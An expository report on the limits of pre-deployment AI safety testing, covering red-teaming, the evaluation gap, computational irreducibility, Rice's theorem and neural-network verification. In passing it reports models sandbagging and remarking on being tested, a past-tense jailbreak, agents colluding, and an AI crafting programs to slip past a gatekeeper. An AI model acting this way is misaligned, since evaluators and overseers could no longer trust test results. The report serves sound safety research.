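# Limits of Pre-Deployment Safety Testing: Can Failures and New Capabilities After Release Be Ruled Out?

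## What testing before release does, and what ruling something out would require

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI system before its developer makes it available for real use, whether by the public, paying customers or the developer's own staff. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, it includes question sets, staged attacks, outside audits and small trials. Developers base major decisions on the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, reports that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing the safeguards they plan to apply as their models grow more capable. That same year, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice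 make a biological or chemical weapon. The developers added these safeguards as a precaution, without having shown that the models gave such help.

### The tests and the testers

Much of the testing measures capability, meaning what a system can do under the most favourable prompting, tools and effort. Testers usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks on which the system is scored. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models answered 36% correctly in 2023 and around 95% by mid-2026, according to the *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Scores that high no longer separate a very capable model from a better one, so testers have to keep building harder sets.

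Dangerous-capability tests apply the same method to skills that worry the developer, such as finding ways into computer networks, handling pathogens or deceiving people. The tester reports whether the model has crossed a threshold that calls for extra safeguards. A fair answer depends on elicitation, which means getting a system to show its full capability. Testers may give the model tools, examine a version without the usual refusals, or make small changes to its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes all of these as attempts to stop tests from underestimating the worst case.

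Propensity, as distinct from capability, is what a system tends to do in the situations it meets. A model may be able to deceive but almost never do it, and one without any dangerous skill may still flatter a user into a bad decision. To test propensity, testers put the model into constructed situations, such as a task during which it learns that its operators are about to shut it down, and record how often it misbehaves. The result depends heavily on which situations the testers thought of. It also depends on whether the model recognises the situation as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

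In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour by any means they can devise, and they report the attacks that worked. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing, but its findings depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attacks they run and what tools the model has. There are usually many failures to find. One competition cited by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems already in production. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, because red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have little access or money.

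Developers run much of this testing themselves, largely with methods they designed, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. Outside evaluation partly remedies this. An outside evaluator gets some access to the model before release, runs its own tests and reports its own conclusions, though it may decline to draw any. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model remarked on being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of how well its behaviour matched its developer's intentions. Access also depends on politics. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that the US government had asked American laboratories to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and dropped the request in October 2026.

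Limited trials bring in people who are not professional testers. An uplift study gives one group access to the model, withholds it from another, and measures how much better the first group does at a task, such as planning a biological attack. A beta test opens the system to a small set of real users, who report what goes wrong. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed, and released it to the public on July 9, 2026. The advantage of a beta test over the methods described so far is that users supply the inputs instead of testers, though the users are few and hand-picked.

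### Impossible, rare, or not seen

Suppose a tester holds 10,000 conversations with a model and it never gives dangerous instructions. The tester could report that they saw no failures, that failures are rarer than some stated rate (perhaps one in a thousand), or that this failure is impossible. People easily treat these claims as interchangeable, but they require very different evidence.

Saying that no failures were seen in testing requires only an accurate record and a tester who would recognise a failure. Saying that failures occur in fewer than one in a thousand conversations also requires test conversations that resemble a random sample of those the system will have in use. Statistics can then give an upper bound on the failure rate at a stated confidence level. Saying that failure is impossible requires either a test of every input the system could receive or a proof based on how the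 system works.

Testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1969) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming*. His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, part of a computer his university had installed. He asked how anyone could know that it multiplied correctly. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years, so a tester can only sample. If a fault affected one pair in a million, a test of a million random pairs would miss it more than a third of the time, and the circuit would give wrong answers for some 18 billion pairs.

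Taken literally, the remark goes too far. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by trying every one, and that a test does establish correctness for the inputs it covered. Neither point helps much with language models. A twenty-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand words can take 10^80 forms. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so a good answer to a prompt does not guarantee a good answer the next time the same prompt is used.

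Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the machine as a black box. He concluded in the shorter *Structured programming* that a proof of correctness "should depend only upon the program text". Engineers can reason this way about a multiplier because people designed its parts to do particular jobs. A language model, however, consists of billions or trillions of numbers adjusted by training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Whether better methods could change this is a separate question. One argument, based on computational irreducibility, is that for some processes no method can find the outcome much faster than running them.

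### What changes between test and use

A bound on the failure rate from testing applies to real use only as far as the test conditions do. The inputs, the system and the scale can all change.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used in testing and those met in use. For example, a safeguard that holds in English can fail when the same request arrives in a language that was rare in the training data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse, such as an AI-assisted scam in East Africa that runs through mobile-money platforms in a local language. An English test set built around credit cards would not include such a scam.

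The system may change too. People use a model inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The developer may later rewrite the instructions or retrain the model, and a business customer may connect it to a database or an email account that testing did not include. If the model's weights can be downloaded, anyone can retrain it, which may remove its safeguards. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues therefore want evaluation reports to record the system version, environment, elicitation method and success criteria. Without those details, a result is hard to apply to any other configuration.

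Scale alone can expose failures that testing missed. More than a billion people use conversational AI each week. If a billion of them each had one conversation a week with the same system, and it failed badly once in every ten million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but users would encounter it about 100 times a week. Long tasks also make rare errors matter more. Dijkstra noted that if each component of a program is correct with probability p, a program of N components is correct with probability about p^N. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that works through many steps. At 99.9% reliability per step, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Agents working together can also miscoordinate, come into conflict or collude,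 and testing one agent alone can't reveal this.

Any of these changes may lead to an unforeseen capability or an unforeseen failure, and the two call for different evidence. An unforeseen capability is something the system can do that nobody had measured. It may be useful or harmless, and the system may have had it all along but needed a better prompt or tool to show it. An unforeseen failure is bad behaviour in use that the tests did not predict, and it may involve no new ability. For example, a chatbot can encourage a delusion using only its known ability to hold a conversation.

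One clear success nearly proves that a model has a capability, provided it had not memorised the answer or got lucky, but repeated unsuccessful attempts may show only that the testers did not try hard enough. One instance of a failure proves that it can happen but is almost no evidence of how often it does. In both cases, the worst result testers find is a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues conclude that current testing is "not yet sufficient" to rule out any particular dangerous ability or form of misbehaviour.

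### The evaluation gap

Bengio, Clare and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict a system's real-world usefulness or risk. A test may overstate a system's benefits and also miss its harms. The researchers attribute the gap to three limitations of current methods.

Many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are supposed to measure. Multiple-choice questions, for example, let a model find the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Scores can also be too low. In experiments, models have done worse under evaluation than they do elsewhere, a pattern called sandbagging. Some dangerous skills are also hard to measure because a realistic test would have the model carry out part of the dangerous work.

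Benchmark performance alone also does not reliably predict behaviour in use. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as the originals. A medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results. The warmth study is more telling because it compares models before and after a known change.

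The remaining limitation is foresight. General-purpose systems have so many uses that testers cannot list every way the systems might fail. For example, researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense, which seems obvious only in hindsight. Better benchmark design should reduce the measurement errors, and trials with real users should improve the predictions. Foresight looks like the hardest of the three to fix, because testing for known failures more carefully does not find the ones nobody has thought of.

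The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers evidence from before December 2025. The January 2025 edition received two interim updates (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025), but the 2026 edition appears to have had none by early December 2026. Two broader assessments from July 2026, the Singapore Consensus and the report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reach much the same view of testing, but the three are not independent, because Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on the steering committee in Singapore. The July documents mostly add emphasis. The Singapore group now treats behaviour that undermines oversight, including evaluation awareness, as a major practical obstacle to safety testing. The UN panel lists measurement after release, with real users and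 real tasks, among the remedies, and notes that AI producers still have no common standard for analysing how people use their systems while protecting privacy.

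## The argument from computational irreducibility

Testers miss some failures because nobody thought of the right case, and more time or imagination might have caught them. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created Mathematica, argues that for many systems, including capable AI, complete foresight is impossible even in principle, because no method can find out what the system will do much faster than running it. He calls this property computational irreducibility.

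### Rule 30

Wolfram came to the idea of computational irreducibility in the 1980s through cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour step by step under a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, every cell is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them by writing black as 1 and white as 0, listing a rule's eight next colours in a standard order, and reading the result as a binary number (Zwirn, 2023, *Explaining Emergence*).

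Rule 30 turns a cell black if exactly one of the three cells is black, or if the left one is white and the other two are black. Otherwise the cell turns white. A single black cell produces these first five rows:

```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

Much of Rule 30's pattern soon looks random. Under Rule 158, by contrast, the odd rows follow one repeating pattern and the even rows another. Anyone who knows this can write down the millionth row, which has about two million cells, without computing the rows before it. Computing every row in turn would take about a trillion cell updates. For Rule 30, Zwirn reports, there seems to be no way to find a given row without computing all the earlier ones.

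*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) traces the general claim to a 1985 paper in which Wolfram conjectured that most systems have no shortcut for predicting their behaviour. In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram derived irreducibility from his Principle of Computational Equivalence. This principle, itself a conjecture, holds that nearly all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple can carry out equally sophisticated computations. If so, even a mathematician with a supercomputer cannot systematically predict such a process faster than it runs.

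Some features of an irreducible process can still be predicted or proved without running it. Wolfram calls these features "pockets of reducibility" and holds that every irreducible process contains infinitely many of them. For example, when Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, the leftmost cell of the pattern is black in every row, because the rule turns a cell black whenever only its right-hand neighbour is black. We therefore know the colour of that cell in the billionth row without computing the rows before it.

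### From cellular automata to AI

A few months after the release of ChatGPT, Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, applied the idea to AI. Step by step, his argument runs as follows:

1. A process whose behaviour is not obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of anyone trying to predict it.
2. So there is in general no way to find out what it will do except by running it, or by doing as much work as running it would take.
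3. An AI system that uses the full power of computation is a process of this kind, or works in an environment that contains such processes.
4. To guarantee that the system will never do anything bad, someone must know something about its behaviour in every situation, including those nobody has run.
5. Therefore nobody can give that guarantee, and a surprise always remains possible.

The conclusion follows only if nobody can prove that an AI will not behave badly. Wolfram grants that an irreducible system may have particular features "one can be sure about", but he believes that nobody could prove that an AI will never do anything "crazy", on any realistic definition of the word. He asserts this without deriving it from the principle, and the argument is much weaker without it.

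Wolfram applies the same reasoning to tests. If people let an AI make large decisions because it did well on everything they tried, they still cannot know from those tests what it will do after an earthquake unlike any before. He thinks the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to build a computationally reducible system, which cannot use the full power of computation. He adds that nobody can prove that human leaders will never do anything crazy either.

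### Machines that almost add one

Wolfram, in *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, an essay from July 2026, looks for the same problem in the smallest programs he can find. His main examples are Turing machines, a minimal model of a computer. A head moves along a tape of cells. At each step it reads the cell under it, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right, and may switch between a few internal states. Wolfram wrote a number n on the tape in binary, ran the machine until its head had moved further right than where it started, and read off the result. Many of these machines appear to compute n + 1. Three of them go wrong like this:

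| Machine | Correct for n = | First failure at n = | Right answer | Machine's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 states | 0 to 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 states | 0 to 14 | 15 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 states | 0 to 62 | 63 | 64 | 72 |

In binary, 7, 15 and 63 are 111, 1111 and 111111. To add one to such a number, a machine has to carry through every digit. The machine that fails at 7 normally moves left, carrying where necessary, then moves back right without changing anything. But when the number ends in 111, the head makes some extra moves on the way back and writes wrong digits. So the machine fails at 7, 15, 23 and every eighth number after that. The machine that fails at 15 does so for every number ending in 1111, which is one number in sixteen.

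A tester who started at 0 and worked upwards would record 63 correct answers in a row from the 4-state machine before it failed. Until then, its answers would match those of the more than nine million 4-state machines that always get the sum right. Natural scientists assume that a pattern they have seen often enough will continue. Wolfram thinks this works because they concentrate on regularities that lie in pockets of reducibility. Someone testing a program does not know whether the cases tried so far lie in a pocket that excludes the remaining cases.

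He gives an example from arithmetic. Every prime number except 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3. In a count of the first 100,000 primes, the remainder-2 group is ahead, and its lead appears permanent. That group first falls behind at the 23,338,590,792nd prime.

Wolfram's survey of small machines also implies, though he does not draw this conclusion, that a finite set of tests can sometimes rule out failure. Among faulty machines that almost compute n + 1, the latest first failure comes at 3 for machines with two states, at 15 for three states and at 63 for four. If the survey is right, a 4-state machine that passes every number from 0 to 63 must be correct for all numbers. This method requires knowing how the machine is built and surveying all machines of that size, about four billion in this case. Nobody could survey all neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers.

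Random sampling would also catch these particular machines easily. If a tester drew 100 numbers at random from a wide range, the machine that fails on one number in sixteen would pass all 100 tests less than 0.2% of the time. It looks reliable only to someone who tries small numbers and then trusts it with large ones, which is a simple case of distribution shift.

Wolfram has more general doubts about random sampling. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a formula, and the formula may never generate the kind of input on which the program fails. He also sees no lower limit on how rare a failure can be. He compares this with the busy beaver problem, which asks how long a program of a given size can run before it stops. As the program size increases, this maximum grows faster than any computable function. In his surveys of simple programs, exceptions sometimes turned up only after millions,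 billions or trillions of cases.

But if a failure is too rare for a large random sample to catch, users with similar inputs will seldom meet it. Such a sample can't rule the failure out, but it can still support the claim that the failure is rarer than some stated rate. The remaining danger comes from very heavy use, inputs unlike the sample, and attackers who deliberately search for the failing case.

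An older experiment suggests that very small machines are often predictable. In *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) ran some three million 3-state machines on the inputs 0 to 20. The machines computed 3,886 different functions, and a machine's first eight outputs were enough to identify its function. They then picked 1,684 machines that had not finished on some inputs within 1,000 steps, and had a program predict the missing results from the known ones. The program made 45 wrong predictions at first. After an adjustment and a longer check, it made none, though it found no answer for eight machines. Those eight used the most time and tape, and one needed 894 million steps to finish.

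These results do not contradict Wolfram's. Zenil and colleagues wrote their inputs as strings of ones instead of binary digits and did not test inputs beyond 20, so their finding about the first eight outputs is itself an inference from a short range. Their experiment shows that a program can often compute a small machine's output faster than the machine does, and that the exceptions are the machines that do the most computation.

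### A complicated process that always works

Wolfram's own counter-example is a three-colour cellular automaton meant to double its input. It starts with a block of n non-white cells and should end with 2n. He found many rules that do this. Others work for a while and then fail, with first failures at 14, 24 and 32 in three of his examples.

One rule that produces a disorderly pattern doubles n without failure up to n = 100,000. The pattern settles after roughly 7.16n steps, with fluctuations that look random, and Wolfram knows of no argument that rules out a failure at larger n. A second disorderly rule takes about 9n steps, and its fluctuations look just as random, but he can prove that its doubling never fails.

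The proof starts with the white boundary at the edge of the pattern, which Wolfram calls the rind. The rule allows the rind only to stay where it is or move left, so the pattern inside cannot spread. The pattern could still fail to settle if the rind stopped for good while the cells inside repeated a cycle forever. Only two colours occur inside, and those cells follow Rule 122, another of the 256 simple rules. The rind could stop for good only if the active colour died out and left the inside uniform. Under Rule 122 the active colour never dies out, because a row with an active cell always produces another row with one. The rind therefore keeps moving left until everything settles, and the automaton doubles every input.

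The proof works without predicting what the inside of the pattern will look like at step 500, because correct doubling depends on the boundary and on one simple fact about the cells inside. The process looks as disordered as those that fail, but it has a pocket of reducibility that happens to contain the property people want.

Wolfram also proved that some 2-state Turing machines always compute n + 1. He showed by induction that such a machine turns a 0 followed by m ones into a 1 followed by m zeros, for every m. A finite proof like this covers infinitely many inputs, which no list of passed tests can do by itself. But the search for a proof may never end. If it has found nothing so far, the machine may be faulty, or the proof may be longer than any the search has reached.

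### What irreducibility means exactly

Under Wolfram's original definition, a process is irreducible if the only way to know step n is to go through all the steps before it. Zwirn and Delahaye object that this is too strict. A program could compute a slightly altered version of each row of Rule 30 and correct only the last one. It would never produce the true earlier rows, but it would hardly be a shortcut.

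Their own definition begins with an enumerating program, which computes the first result of a process, then the second, and so on up to the nth. An approximation of this program may produce different intermediate results, provided that a short computation turns each one into the corresponding true result. "Short" means taking much less time than the fastest enumerating program needs per step on average. A process is computationally irreducible if every program that can compute its nth result, for every n, is an approximation of this kind, and so must also compute something close to each earlier result.

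They then prove that no program can compute the results of an irreducible process faster than the fastest enumerating program, apart from a constant factor. By the definition of irreducibility, any program that computes the nth result also computes something close to each earlier result. Adding a short conversion at each of these points makes the program print all the true results, and the n conversions add negligible time in total. The altered program is an enumerating program, so it can't be faster than the fastest one. The original takes about as long, so it can't be faster either.

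*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) relaxed the definition to allow for mixed cases. A process whose odd-numbered results are irreducible and whose even-numbered results are always 1 still seems irreducible, even though half of its results take no work to predict. Zwirn therefore calls a process irreducible if the condition holds for infinitely many n, and strongly irreducible if it holds for every n. Under the looser definition, an irreducible process can still produce a long run of easily predicted results.

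### How far the argument reaches

The theorem applies to irreducible processes, but as of 2023 nobody had proved that any process met the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye list Rule 30 only as a candidate, and Zwirn called the existence of an irreducible function an open problem. Complicated-looking behaviour does not prove that a particular AI system is irreducible.

A predictable process can look irreducible because of how it is represented. The sequence 1, 2, 5, 10, 21, 42, 85 looks irregular in decimal, but in binary it is 1, 10, 101, 1010 and so on. Zenil and colleagues found that writing outputs as decimal numbers could prevent their prediction program from detecting simple patterns. Zwirn cites an experiment in which researchers rewrote the rules of a predictable game in an equivalent form and got a process that appeared to be irreducible.

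Zwirn and Delahaye do prove a related result about universal machines, which can run any program. No universal machine can be faster than the standard ones by more than roughly the square of a logarithm, so no single method can predict every program much faster than running it. A particular program, such as Rule 30 or a given AI model, might still have a shortcut.

Irreducibility also concerns an unlimited series of results. Zwirn and Delahaye note that the fastest way to produce any single finite result is a program that prints it. If someone had a table of an AI system's responses to every possible input up to some length, they could look up its behaviour without running it. A system with a finite set of inputs is therefore never irreducible in the strict sense. This is of little use to a tester, because someone would first have to run the system on every input to fill in the table, and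 there are far too many inputs.

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, makes the point more practically. The theorem compares how running times grow as n increases without limit, and ignores constant factors. He illustrates this with programs that count bacteria whose number doubles every generation. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time scales far worse than one that doubles the total each generation, but up to the tenth generation it can still finish first if the better program is clumsily written. A process may therefore be irreducible and still be predictable over the period that matters. The theorem is also compatible with a predictor that runs a thousand times faster than the process, for example on faster hardware.

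The argument's most important limit, when applied to testing, is that irreducibility only rules out shortcuts for predicting what a model will do, and a test actually runs the model. A tester who holds 10,000 conversations with a model knows what it did in each. Irreducibility casts doubt on the tester's conclusions about conversations nobody has held. It also means that a test may have to last as long as the behaviour it is meant to reveal. If an agent's decisions after a month of work are irreducible, a one-day trial cannot show for certain what they will be, and the tester may also have to simulate the agent's surroundings.

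Coarse features of untested cases may be predictable even when the details are not. Tabatabaei Ghomi describes work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who merged neighbouring cells of an automaton into larger blocks. At this lower resolution, some apparently irreducible rules behaved like much simpler ones. One of his examples is Rule 110, which can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. But Zwirn notes that the method does not seem to work on Rule 30, and Zenil and colleagues point out that nobody knows in general whether such a prediction will keep working for all starting conditions and any number of steps.

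An experiment that Wolfram describes in *Can AI Solve Science?* also had mixed results. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one cellular automaton, then gave it the top half of a pattern and had it predict the bottom half. The network was mostly right where the behaviour was simple. Where the behaviour was complicated, the prediction was often "vaguely right", but the details were wrong, and it tended to get worse after a small error.

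It is unclear whether unsafe behaviour is a coarse feature. A model's tendency to flatter its users probably is, since it shows up across many conversations and does not depend on exact wording. But whether a particular string of characters will get past the model's safeguards may depend on fine detail. A single answer about whether AI behaviour is predictable would ignore this difference.

Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility excludes prediction only for all cases at once, over unlimited time, or with perfect precision. No real science meets those standards. Weather forecasts, for example, are useful without being certain, and forecasters score them on a scale from good to bad. His objection is strong against its target, a philosophical theory that treats irreducible phenomena as unpredictable for any observer. It is weaker against Wolfram's claim about AI, because a guarantee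 that a system will never do anything bad has to cover all cases. This limits the objection only when someone wants such a guarantee, since a low rate of failure can be predicted without covering every case.

### Single passes, long reasoning and loops

Wolfram's third premise, that AI systems are irreducible processes, did not fit the chatbots of 2023 very well, as he acknowledged. In most neural networks, the input passes through the layers once, whereas a Turing machine can keep reworking its earlier results indefinitely. Without this reprocessing, he wrote, a computation is necessarily "shallow" and cannot show irreducibility.

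ChatGPT does have one loop, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Wolfram suspected that this would, in a formal sense, let a sufficiently enlarged version carry out any computation, though it would have to write out the successive states of a Turing machine as a very long text. In practice, he thought, ChatGPT's computation was almost entirely shallow.

Models that reason at length use this loop much more. They write out intermediate steps, sometimes a great many, and each step becomes input for later ones. An agent adds a second loop, in which it acts, observes the result and acts again. If it also writes and runs a program, its behaviour depends on a computation that can be as deep as any other. By Wolfram's reasoning, these changes remove the feature that kept earlier systems from being irreducible. His third premise also allows for an irreducible environment,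 and an agent working on the internet has a far more complicated environment than a chatbot answering one question.

A long chain of steps is not necessarily irreducible, though. If a model would have given the same answer without writing out its reasoning, there was a shortcut. An agent may take a thousand steps to complete a task whose outcome was easy to predict. Under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, a computation is irreducible only if every program that gets the answer passes close to all the intermediate results, and the length of a transcript cannot establish that. Long reasoning and loops therefore make irreducible behaviour possible, but they do not show how much of a model's behaviour is irreducible.

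Nor does a shallow computation make a guarantee easy, because the number of possible inputs would be an obstacle even without any irreducibility.

In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram writes less cautiously about neural networks than he did in 2023. He argues that training assembles "lumps of irreducible computation" that happen to satisfy the training objective. The result is unlikely to be a mechanism people can understand, and some of the irreducibility may "spurt out" as unexpected behaviour. He compares such systems to trained wild animals. His argument is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that a single pass is too shallow to be irreducible, unless the lumps appear only when the network runs in a loop.

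### Wolfram's replies

Wolfram argues against using only programs whose behaviour people can foresee, because if people could foresee everything a program would do, they could write down the answer without running it. This is true of complete foresight, but safety usually requires much less. A programmer can prove that a sorting program always puts a list in order and still need to run it to find out what the sorted list is. Wolfram partly concedes this when he says that wild behaviour may be acceptable as long as the program keeps some property that matters. He warns, however, that a long list of proven facts about a program may still leave out the one its users care about.

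Another response is to bound the probability of failure rather than rule failure out. Wolfram accepts that simple probability arguments work if failures are spread evenly and the samples are independent. He maintains that "eventually one always has to confront computational irreducibility", but he does not explain how irreducibility would invalidate a bound from a proper random sample. The better objection is that real users' inputs may not resemble the sample, but this problem applies to any system, whether or not it is computationally irreducible.

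For software in general, Wolfram recommends looking inside a program as it runs. When he plotted the whole pattern of some doubling automata, he could see at once that they were correct, whereas he would have learned little from a list of their outputs. He admits that realistic neural networks are very hard to visualise in this way. For AI that runs large parts of society, he advises arranging human life so that the AI's surprises do not fundamentally matter, much as people already live with the weather.

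The rind in his doubling automaton suggests a more specific version of that advice. People may be able to prove something about a simple boundary even if they can't predict what happens inside it. Suppose an AI agent issues refunds through a small program that rejects any amount over $100. If the program is correct and is the only way to issue refunds, the agent cannot issue a $200 refund, however unpredictable its reasoning is. A boundary like this works for harms that a simple rule can describe. Bad medical advice is harder to stop because no simple rule separates it from good advice.

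### "100% safe AI"

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws a broader conclusion from several impossibility results, but he mentions irreducibility only briefly. He cites it next to Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of programs that no general method can decide, and later quotes Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that irreducible processes can be predictable at a coarse level. His main argument is a separate proof about AI that is smarter than any human. If a person could predict all the decisions of such a system, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

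Yampolskiy accepts that such a system would be partly predictable. Developers of chess and Go programs did not know which moves their programs would make, but correctly expected them to try to win. He also accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. He concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", but that people can still work towards safer AI.

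The proof assumes that predicting a decision takes the same intelligence as making it. But a person could predict the decision by running a copy of the system, which takes computing power but no special intelligence. This is the only method of prediction that irreducibility allows. The step from unpredictable actions to unsafe ones also needs more support. A proof that a system could never send a message outside its own computer would rule out that behavior even if none of the system's decisions could be predicted.

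## Undecidability, hard verification and hidden triggers

Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do a given thing, which also limits the search for such proofs.

### Rice's theorem

The oldest result of this kind concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a program D could, someone could write a program G that takes the text of any program and runs D to determine whether that program halts when given its own text. G then loops forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When G is given its own text, D's output is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

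Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The proof turns a question about halting into a question about the property. Suppose someone has a procedure that correctly judges whether any program is safe, meaning that it never deletes the user's files. To find out whether program M halts on input w, they write a new program that simulates M on w without touching any files, then deletes the user's files if the simulation stops. The new program is safe exactly when M never halts on w, so a correct verdict on its safety would settle whether M halts, which no procedure can do for every M and w. The same argument works for other properties if the deletion is replaced by some behaviour that gets a different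 verdict from doing nothing forever.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to a hypothetical general AI that can carry out any computation and rewrite its own program. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify all such systems without errors, without gaps and in reasonable time. The paper argues that restricting the AI to finite hardware does not help, because the certificate would have to cover every finite configuration the system might turn itself into, and that a second AI acting as supervisor would be just as hard to certify as the first. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can in principle check one fixed, finite system, and that an unverifiable system may still be safe.

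The paper also proves that any scheme that observes a system on finitely many inputs can miss bad behaviour, since a system could behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. This is correct, but it applies only to schemes that observe behaviour, not to proofs based on the program itself, such as Wolfram's for machines that add one.

Gumbau Mezquita's argument about whether a safe system's successor will be safe also has a gap. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every starting program whether one round of changes preserves its safety status. The paper then concludes that this holds even when the starting program is known to be safe, but its own example contradicts that. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification always produces a program that answers at most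 one input. Anyone who knows that the first program is safe therefore knows that the next one won't be. The conclusion does hold for some other rules of self-modification, so whether it applies to a given system depends on how that system changes itself.

### What a checker can still do

Rice's theorem concerns a procedure that has to judge every program, including programs written to defeat it. Many individual programs are easy to judge. For example, an engineer can prove that a calculator adds correctly by showing that it handles one column of digits and the carry correctly, then using induction to extend the result to all columns.

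Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what a gatekeeper can still do when reading programs written by an AI and deciding which may run. If the rule is "never do X", the gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation by running the program until it does X. But no procedure can confirm every program that complies. For example, a program might check the even numbers from 4 upwards and do X if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026. The program passed every test Pérez-Acle gave it, up to a million steps.

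For some rules, no procedure can confirm every violation either. For example, a program may be required to publish the same report whatever secret it receives, or to eventually answer every request.

A time limit makes all these questions decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until time is up. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict on that program that arrives well before the limit is wrong. This resembles computational irreducibility, but it has been proved for programs built to defeat the checker.

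The gatekeeper can avoid the problem by turning away programs it cannot judge. It needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must reject. For example, eBPF is a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

Programs that defeat simple tests also seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and 1.6% of them performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. No unsafe program of any length got through a test of 128 steps or more. However, a capable AI would not write programs at random, especially if it wanted to get past the gatekeeper.

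### What it costs to verify a neural network

A neural network that passes each input through its layers once always finishes its computation, so Rice's theorem does not rule out checking it. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a number if it is positive and output zero otherwise. While the same units stay switched on, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse, but n units can be on or off in up to 2^n combinations.

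A verifier searches a specified range of inputs for one that breaks the required property. Showing that none exists proves the property for the whole range. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, cite an earlier proof that this verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. No known method for solving NP-complete problems avoids exponential time in the worst case.

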